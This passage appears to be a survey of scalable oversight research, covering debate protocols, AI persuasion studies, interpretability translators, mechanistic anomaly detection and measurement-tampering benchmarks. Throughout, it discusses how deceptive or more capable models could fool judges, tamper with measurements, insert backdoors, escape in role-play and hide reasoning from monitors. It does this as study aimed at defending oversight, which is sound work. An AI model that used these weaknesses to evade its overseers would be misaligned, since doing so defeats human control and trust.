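Machine checking is becoming more common. Quartz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had released solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with Lean proofs that had no gaps. Anthropic says Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But in late October, OpenAI claimed a result on another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, and kept the 1,147-page proof private. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Few fields are as well suited to output evaluation as mathematics, and even there people still have to read much of the work.

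### Critique, decomposition and debate

Where no formal checker exists, AI systems can do part of the checking and leave a smaller question for the human. In critique, one model produces the work, another points out possible flaws, and the human decides whether each flaw is real. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also found signs that models have information about flaws that they can't or don't include in their critiques. A critique that reports no flaws is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound, and reading the critic's activations might reveal flaws that its critique left out.

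Another approach is decomposition, which splits the work into parts. OpenAI tried this on books in 2021 with a model that summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until one summary covered the whole book. A person could grade each step by comparing a summary with the summaries it came from, which is much faster than reading the book. But the person has to trust the lower levels. If a passage contains a clue that only matters 30 chapters later, its summary may leave the clue out, and someone grading the higher levels wouldn't know it was missing.

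Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to find such gaps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI system writes the code, and a second, the critic, claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing through it. The critic challenges one step, a call to a library, and the first system quotes the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A human judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

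### What a judge can decide in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and compared it to a game. To prove that White wins from a chess position, you have to show a good answer to every possible defence. With two choices at each of 50 moves, there are 2⁵⁰ lines of play, about a quadrillion. But if two perfect players play the position out, they follow only one line. A judge who can recognise checkmate can see who won, and because neither player could have done better, that result also shows whether White can win from the original position.

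The general result concerns questions of the form

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … ∀xₙ φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

which asks whether there is a choice x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a choice x₃, and so on, that makes the statement φ true. One debater chooses the values after each ∃ and tries to make φ true. The other chooses those after each ∀ and tries to make it false. The judge evaluates φ only once, on the values they chose.

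Questions of this form are as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any PSPACE question by watching two optimal debaters, but can decide only NP questions by reading a single written argument. Most computer scientists believe NP is a much smaller class than PSPACE.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computation, and that the judge gets the last step right. The debaters must also really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Even if debaters reduce a dispute about a ten-year business plan to one narrow question, people judge it much less reliably than they evaluate a formula.

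### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computation, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that x is prime. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of her statements is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice can then split the range he picks into ten more. The strategy works even though Alice couldn't find the flaw either. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in experiments.

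Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument. In the software example, the coding system would have to document every part of the program in advance. This loses much of debate's efficiency, which comes from examining only the disputed part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the step-by-step format but change Bob's job. In prover-estimator debate, each round goes as follows:

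1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to discuss in the next round.

A human judges only the small claim that remains at the end. Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count for more, Alice's reward for a round is

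reward = s(outcome − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the claim. The outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, judged by Bob's estimates for the subclaims or, in the last round, by the human. The sign s is +1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she accepted it. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In the example, Bob can say that x is certainly not prime and that each of Alice's ten statements is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because exactly one statement is false. Suppose Alice picks a statement at random and says that 0.9 is too low. If the debate then settles whether the statement is true, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is.

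Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't profitably dispute on average. Their bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in general Alice has to use fewer subclaims than in this example.

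The cost falls on honest provers, because Bob can defeat a delicate argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. The protocol therefore works only for true claims that have a stable argument. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

for every such pattern of errors. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority verdict on the drug has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, since ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. The protocol is thus better suited to conclusions with many overlapping pieces of evidence than to long chains in which every step is essential. It rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are fragile.

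Even a stable argument may give a weak signal for training. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate, or about 1/4,000 when ρ = 4 and d = 5. She also has to know the answer to every subclaim. The definition of stability in an early preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed.

A proof in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) suggests that the second debater may add less than the 2018 theorem implies. In the paper's formal model, a debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be replaced by an argument from a single prover with the same guarantees, presumably because the judge could run the opponent's strategy itself. A human judge would take far longer than an AI to do this, so the opponent would still save the judge a great deal of work.

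### How well judges do in experiments

Even the simplest form of assistance can help. In a 2022 experiment, Anthropic let people chat with an unreliable language model while they answered exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. These people did substantially better than either the model alone or people without the model.

Experiments on debate usually hide a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), human judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read while two people who had read them argued for different answers. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters were language models. Human judges were right 88% of the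 time, compared with 60% without debate, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate also helped model judges when the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but results were mixed when judges and debaters had the same information. The mixed results are more relevant to superhuman models, whose advantage would lie in their reasoning rather than in a text they could quote.

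Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model a rating in each role. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating in the game and H is the opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%. The team then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The table gives their estimates for an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

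| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, 51.7%, only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the 13.5% rate in Mafia may represent more successful oversight.

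The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. More steps help in games where overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do.

In Debate, one of those games, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than reviewers because stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues prompted their models to play these roles, so the results may not apply to a model that has learned to deceive its overseers.

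For training, a judge's accuracy matters less than whether honesty pays. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) therefore measures how much better an AI scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge ends up giving the true answer a probability p, one version of this measure is

advantage of honesty = log p − log(1 − p)

The advantage is zero at p = 0.5 and about 1.4 at p = 0.8. The benchmark relates it to the AI's general skill at arguing, to predict whether a protocol will keep rewarding honesty as models improve.

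### When the judge can be persuaded

Critique, decomposition and debate all end with a human judgement, and AI systems can now shift those judgements more than the best human persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved the ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

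The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Across the groups, persuasion correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's statements that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

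This is a problem for an overseer who relies on one model's account of its own work. Debate might work better, because an equally able opponent can point out false claims. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness. But an opponent alone can't slow the exchange. The AI systems in the first two of Hackenburg's experiments made an average of 37 claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds, which is faster than most people could look them up.

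The persuasion study doesn't measure how often judges get things wrong, since most policy questions have no agreed answer. The AI systems' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, but that does little to help an overseer who has to decide on the day.

Limiting debaters' speed and message length would help. When the researchers held an AI to human levels of both, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. But it was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so judges would also need a way to check claims. Using a probe to read activations would not avoid the problem if the people who label the probe's examples have been persuaded too.

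## Using AI systems to translate internals into language

Critique and debate help people judge what a model writes, and AI systems could also read a model's activations and describe what they find in ordinary language. Olah expected internals to become harder to read once models pass human level, but Hubinger suspected that the difficulty came from the limits of human readers. If he is right, a better reader would solve the problem. However, if a superhuman model has concepts that no human language can express, even a perfect reader couldn't explain them to an overseer.

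Researchers have built or proposed several kinds of translator, which differ in their inputs, their outputs and how their accuracy can be checked.

| Translator | What goes in | What comes out | How people can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labeller | Text that activates a feature | A short label | Whether the label predicts when the feature is active |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer | Against facts the researchers already know |
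| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | A free description | Whether a second model can rebuild the activations from the description |
| Jacobian lens | Activations | A ranked list of words | Whether swapping a listed concept changes the model's answer as expected |
| Teaching model | A conversation with a person | Explanations suited to that person | Whether the person does better on new examples |

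### Labels for features

SAEs can find millions of features, far more than people could name by hand, so researchers usually use a language model to label them. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a one-sentence label. To test the label, a second model uses only that label to predict the feature's activity in other text. Paulo and Belrose describe three versions of this test. In simulation, the second model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature. In detection, it only predicts whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether a highlighted token does. Simulation requires the most computation and a fairly large model.

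The test compares predictions based on a label with recorded activations, so nobody has to judge whether the label sounds right. The score can therefore also be used for training. In 2024, Choi and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose labels scored higher than those of GPT-4, probably a much larger model. But we can't use the score to choose between the labels "true statements" and "statements that people believe", because both lead to the same predictions wherever people are right.

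A label also leaves out much of what a feature does. When Paulo and Belrose replaced features' real activations with values a language model predicted from the features' labels, the results were mostly negative. This is partly because a feature's weaker activations are harder to interpret. In the odd-one-out test, people scored 78% on the passages that activated a feature most strongly, well above their overall average.

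Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took the odd-one-out test. Its scores for individual features correlated closely with people's (0.85), but it found most features somewhat harder to interpret than people did. Paulo and Belrose took this as good news because it suggests that language models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. The result is less encouraging for overseers who need help with features that people can't understand, since the model saved human labour on this test but didn't understand such features.

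Paulo and Belrose also question whether a feature must be describable in a few words to be interpretable. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell intuitively which examples activate it. The grandmasters may have learned to do this with AlphaZero's concepts.

### Answering questions about activations

A label describes a feature in general, but an overseer usually has a question about one case, such as the coach's rook sacrifice. LatentQA means training a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose models of this kind in *Activation Oracles*.

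An activation oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with some extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each set of activations. If v holds the activations from the original model and h holds the oracle's own activations at the placeholder, the researchers replace h in an early layer with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, so that activations from any layer have a comparable influence.

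The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a chat model had received, answering yes/no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

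Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built, for which the best earlier technique did not use internals. The oracle received activations from a conversation in which the model kept its secret, and one direct question. It identified the secret word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier method that read internals did so 4% of the time. For the encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best output-only method on two of the three kinds of secret, so the earlier advantage of outputs depended partly on the tools available for reading internals.

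An oracle can also be right by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any reader of the text would, a problem known as text inversion. To test for this, the researchers taught models invented biographies of 100 people. They gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name and asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% for the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles must have obtained some of this information from the activations, since it was nowhere in the text.

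Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. They also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting hallucinations, so an oracle may add little for such everyday tasks.

Later activation oracles receive more of the model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes feeding activations from several layers and positions to the oracle and training it on text from the model it will read. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. Text inversion still makes these oracles hard to evaluate.

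Vague answers are another obstacle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. Researchers can avoid this by giving the oracle only two answers to choose from. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. It averages the results over both orders of the options, because the oracle may favour whichever comes last.

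### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. One language model, the verbalizer, turns activations h into a written description z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Both start as copies of the model they explain. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), training minimises the average of

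loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. An SAE does something similar, but passes the information through a list of feature strengths instead of a text. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the company reports that the descriptions are uninformative at first but improve as training continues.

An accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that it doesn't show the description is true. The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so they could develop a private code. If the verbalizer mentioned dogs whenever the text was a recipe, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means recipes, and the loss would be low.

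*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how well training corrects implausible descriptions. When the verbalizer started with mostly implausible descriptions, training raised the share of plausible ones only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When it started with more plausible descriptions, training lowered that share from 21% to 7.6%. The researchers don't call the implausible descriptions false, because they can't rule out that a description of dogs captures something about how the model processes a recipe.

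*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions were excellent at identifying the activations they described. They beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, and identified the right activations among 40 candidates 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. But the paper argues that reconstruction can't distinguish a true description from a fluent one with one falsified claim, because training only rewards telling one set of activations from another. This limits its use for oversight, since the falsified claim may be the one an overseer cares about.

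*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that more training with the standard method makes descriptions better at predicting a model's behaviour, but also adds more unsupported details. The paper's alternative scores a description by the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of by a single best guess at the activation. On three families of models, this kept the improvement in prediction and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

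Scores can also make a translator look better than it is. Some activations resemble one another, so a reconstruction may be similar even to activations it wasn't meant to match. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this with

corrected score = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average similarity to mismatched activations. If the floor is 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 is only 75% of the way from chance to a perfect reconstruction. The paper also checks each claim separately, since a good overall score can hide a false one.

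Some claims can't be checked even one at a time. The graders in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compare claims about a text with the text, and claims about what comes next with sampled continuations. They neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because they have nothing to compare them with. But an overseer would often consult the activations to get these claims.

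### Concepts a model can put into words

All these translators assume that a model's internals correspond to words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how far this is true in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer they calculate

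J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which measures how a small change in that layer's activations h changes the final layer's activations h_final at the same position and later ones. They average over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. To read a particular h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words.

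When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

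The lens can read only a small part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues define this part as what a combination of about 25 word directions can reproduce, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. But it strongly influences what the model reports. In one experiment, they told the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice. Swapping only the part of the concept that the lens can read put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%.

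Other processing doesn't depend on these representations. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also tracks the length of each line to break lines in the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, but they did when the researchers asked for the count.

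It matters to an overseer whether asking a question can bring hidden information into words, as it did with the line lengths. The model can also answer a question about the passage's language, but the representation behind that answer doesn't control which language the model writes. Much of the 90% of variation outside the lens's reach seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping, so the figure may be less alarming than it sounds. Still, Gurnee and colleagues warn that if training reinforced a harmful behaviour enough, it could become automatic and would then leave no trace in the lens. They don't claim that monitoring verbalizable representations is sufficient.

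The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases, but only phrases that already exist. If a superhuman model had a concept that no person has, the lens could at best list loosely related words.

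Anthropic also published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In his response, Nanda reports that he replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, because it will miss important things and raise false alarms. He was particularly impressed when the lens suggested that a model had recognised fabricated search results as a prompt injection, because he wouldn't have thought of that explanation himself.

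### Reasoning that is already in language

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can monitor this text without a translator, but it is only useful if it contains the reasoning that determines the answer. There is reason to expect this on hard problems, because a model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce the next token. On a long problem, it benefits from writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

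An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this. When they suppressed a model's strongest verbalizable representations, it became much worse at solving maths problems directly. It lost far less accuracy when it could write out the steps, presumably because the written steps stored information that the activations would otherwise have held.

The same argument implies that chains of thought will become less informative. A more capable model can do more before it writes the next token, so it has less need to write down any particular step, including one that would worry an overseer. Nanda calls chains of thought incredibly useful for monitoring current models but doesn't think this will last forever. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had declined in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from evidence such as its chain of thought. This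 fits Nanda's expectation, though a decline in one model could have other causes.

Nanda also considers models that might reason in activations instead of text. Overseers would need a translator from the start, and long training in this kind of reasoning might move the models' representations away from anything that corresponds to words. Overseers would then lose both the readable reasoning and the easiest way to translate what replaced it.

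### Assistants and teachers

A more general proposal is to train AI assistants solely to help people oversee other AI systems. They would have to be superhuman at oversight but not at anything else. Supporters argue that this is feasible because problems are often hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, an assistant might search millions of prompts for one that makes a model give dangerous advice, and a person or another model can then confirm the problem by reading the advice. Each confirmed case becomes training data. The final test of the assistant would be whether people who have used it can correctly answer questions about the model being overseen.

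The proposal has the same weakness as output evaluation. If a model cheats in a way that fools expert programmers, nobody can confirm the assistant's finding by looking at the code. People could still check the finding if the model's complicated reasoning consists of simpler concepts that they can verify individually. This is plausible when the reasoning combines familiar concepts, but its smallest parts may be unfamiliar.

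In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should teach people how it works. In agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with a person, estimates what the person knows and misunderstands, and chooses its explanations accordingly. They imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that would answer a player's questions and notice that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. The model could then invent a name for an unfamiliar concept and design puzzles that introduce it gradually.

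A model that teaches a person a concept succeeds if the person understands it, so the natural test is to give the person new positions and see whether they can predict the model's choices. This measures understanding without requiring a written definition of the concept. But the result also depends on the student's background and on how the conversation goes, which makes controlled comparisons difficult. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing some of the students with language models, although a person may still be unable to learn a concept that a language model can.

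The method also relies on the model to cooperate. Kim and colleagues concede that it may not suit a deceptive model, which could teach people a false picture of itself. They suggest combining it with "open-model surgery", in which researchers switch off or amplify parts of a model while it explains what is changing, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers control. The idea is still hypothetical, and it needs researchers who can interpret the changes without the model's help.

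### Checking the translator

A translator may not solve the overseer's problem, because someone still has to decide whether to believe the translation. If people train a translator by rewarding explanations they find convincing, it may become a human simulator and produce explanations that match what they already believe. A second AI system could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second system too.

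One way to limit this regress is to use a translator that is less capable than the model it reads, or good at only one thing. A small model that only labels features has less scope to deceive. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote better labels than GPT-4, so a translator doesn't need great general ability, at least for describing features in ordinary language models. However, oracles and NLAs usually start as copies of the model they read. One reason to build them this way is that models explain their own computations better than a different model does, according to research that Karvonen and colleagues cite. An overseer may therefore have to choose between a translator that is easier to trust and one that is better informed. No experiment has yet shown that a small translator can explain a much stronger model's reasoning.

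Researchers can also test a translator on facts they have planted. Because they know the answers, they can score the translator without trusting it. The tests with secret words and invented biographies show that oracles can find information missing from the text, even in fine-tuned models whose activations the oracles were not trained on. But accuracy of 14% or 21% is far too low for an overseer to rely on a single answer, and a higher score would only show accuracy on facts like the planted ones. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Such an oracle could pass tests on every other concept and still fail to report the one that matters, even if it is present in the activations.

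When nobody knows the right answer, agreement between translators is evidence that a translation is correct. The simplest version is to ask one oracle the same question several times and keep an answer only if enough of the samples agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that this reduces hallucinations. It removes random guesses but not errors that the oracle makes every time.

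Different translators may share errors too. In the odd-one-out test, the scores of the four strongest language models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, but with people's scores at only 0.77 to 0.84. The models might share habits that people lack, but the people also saw far fewer examples, which would lower their scores' correlations with any other scores. Either way, agreement among language models that learned from similar text is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

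Agreement between methods is more convincing when they work differently. When a model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues also estimated directions for these numbers without the lens, by comparing average activations, and interventions along those directions worked in the same bands of layers. Nanda considers this strong additional evidence, because an error in the lens would be unlikely to recur in the other method. However, the researchers knew which numbers to look for, whereas someone overseeing a superhuman model would often not know what the intermediate steps of its reasoning should be.

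## Checks that do not require understanding the internals

An overseer who doesn't know what a superhuman model's intermediate steps should be may still notice that those steps have changed, or that two of the model's answers contradict each other. Neither check requires translating the model's concepts. Developers can also train models so that people have less to translate.

### Good results for an unfamiliar reason

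Mechanistic anomaly detection compares how a model reaches a good-looking result with how it reached such results in cases people trust. The Alignment Research Center (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, explained the idea with the SmartVault:

1. Collect situations in which the predicted video shows the diamond and people are sure that it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this result.
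3. For each new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted video.

A program could do the last two steps, so no person would have to read the explanation. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks identical only because the thief matched the fake to the original, so the usual explanation no longer applies. The overseer can then reject the plan without finding a feature for the diamond or deciding which feature tracks truth and which tracks human belief.

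Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. It assumes that honest and dishonest routes to the same result involve detectably different computation, and that the trusted cases contain almost no tampering. To allow for a little tampering, the Center proposes a cautious rule. Suppose mechanism k accounts for a share pₖ of the good-looking results in the trusted cases, and tampering accounts for at most ε of them. A set S of mechanisms could then be the complete set of harmless ones if

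sum of pₖ over S ≥ 1 − ε

A new result passes only if every set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted results can also explain the new one. Suppose ε is 1% and three mechanisms account for 70%, 29.5% and 0.5% of the trusted results. Every set that explains at least 99% includes the two common mechanisms, but one of these sets omits the rare mechanism. A result that depends on the rare mechanism therefore raises an alarm, whether that mechanism is tampering or something harmless.

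### Why harmless novelty raises the alarm

False alarms are a bigger problem when the model does something new. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, and the AI system later stops a thief with an ingenious defence. The diamond is then safe for a reason that was absent from the trusted cases. The detector may flag this defence just as it would flag a hacked camera, because it measures how much a case differs from the trusted ones, not whether any harm occurred.

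An overseer who rejects everything new gives up much of the benefit of a superhuman model. Some benefit remains, because a plan can be too complicated for any human to follow and still leave the usual link between the diamond and the camera intact. The overseer could instead investigate each alarm, but that means going back to evaluating outputs, at least in the flagged cases.

The Alignment Research Center suggests using several sensors to tell a clever defence from tampering. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. After a successful defence, the two readings agree because the diamond is still there, as in the trusted cases. After a theft, they agree only because someone tampered with both. A detector could check whether the readings still agree for the usual reason, even if the diamond was protected in a new way. This requires a precise definition of "explanation",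 which the Center did not have.

The method also misses deception that has been there from the start. In the invented example of 1,200 statements, the human simulator produces its errors the same way it produces its correct answers, so nothing looks anomalous. The Center hopes to catch a model that cooperates during training and later turns against people, because different mechanisms would explain the two behaviours. But both could also be described as one mechanism, in which the model does whatever serves its goal at the time. Without a definition of what makes two mechanisms different, nobody can say whether a detector would treat these as one or two.

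Theoretical work has made little progress on this point. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda, nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly set aside for now. ARC is concentrating on ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen cases resemble tested ones. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multi-layer perceptron more efficiently than sampling does, but the guarantee holds on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that such estimates may miss.

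### Redwood's measurement-tampering benchmark

Experiments can go ahead without a full theory. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example comes with several yes/no measurements of whether a claim is true. The measurements are always right in trusted examples, but in the others they may all be positive even though the claim is false. A detector learns from the measurements, without separate labels for the truth, and has to rank examples where the claim is true above those where the measurements are falsely positive.

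| Dataset | What the detector has to establish | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "Diamond" object in a list | The contents' shine, hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really makes its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
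| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Signs of each edit in the revised text | Some techniques did better than the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is right | Test cases | No technique clearly beat the simplest baselines |

The best technique on the stories used failed tampering as a source of labels. A robber who takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock may fool the hardness test but not the others. Anyone can then see that the measurements disagree without knowing where the diamond is. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which every measurement was positive. This works only if successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model. It also requires examples of failed tampering, and a superhuman model might produce few.

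An ordinary probe trained on the trusted stories did worse than guessing because it tended to rank fake successes above real ones. But a probe trained on the correct answers was almost perfect, so the model's activations contained the information needed to tell them apart. On the diamond data, Roger and colleagues say in one place that their best techniques come close to the performance of a probe trained on the correct answers, and in another that they fall well short of it.

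The detectors may have failed on function correctness because the model could not reliably distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. It predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. The function correctness and text properties datasets also lack cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence. None of the examples came from an AI system that was trying to avoid detection, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

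### Detectors on models with planted faults

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) returned to models that answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a wrong rule for "Bob", and tested anomaly detectors on them. They suspected that a detector could succeed just by noticing that Alice's name was missing. So they used 16 names for each role, with different names for training and testing the detectors, and detection became much harder on many of the datasets.

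One of their simplest detectors measures how far a case's activations h lie from those of the trusted cases:

distance² = (h − m)ᵀC⁻¹(h − m)

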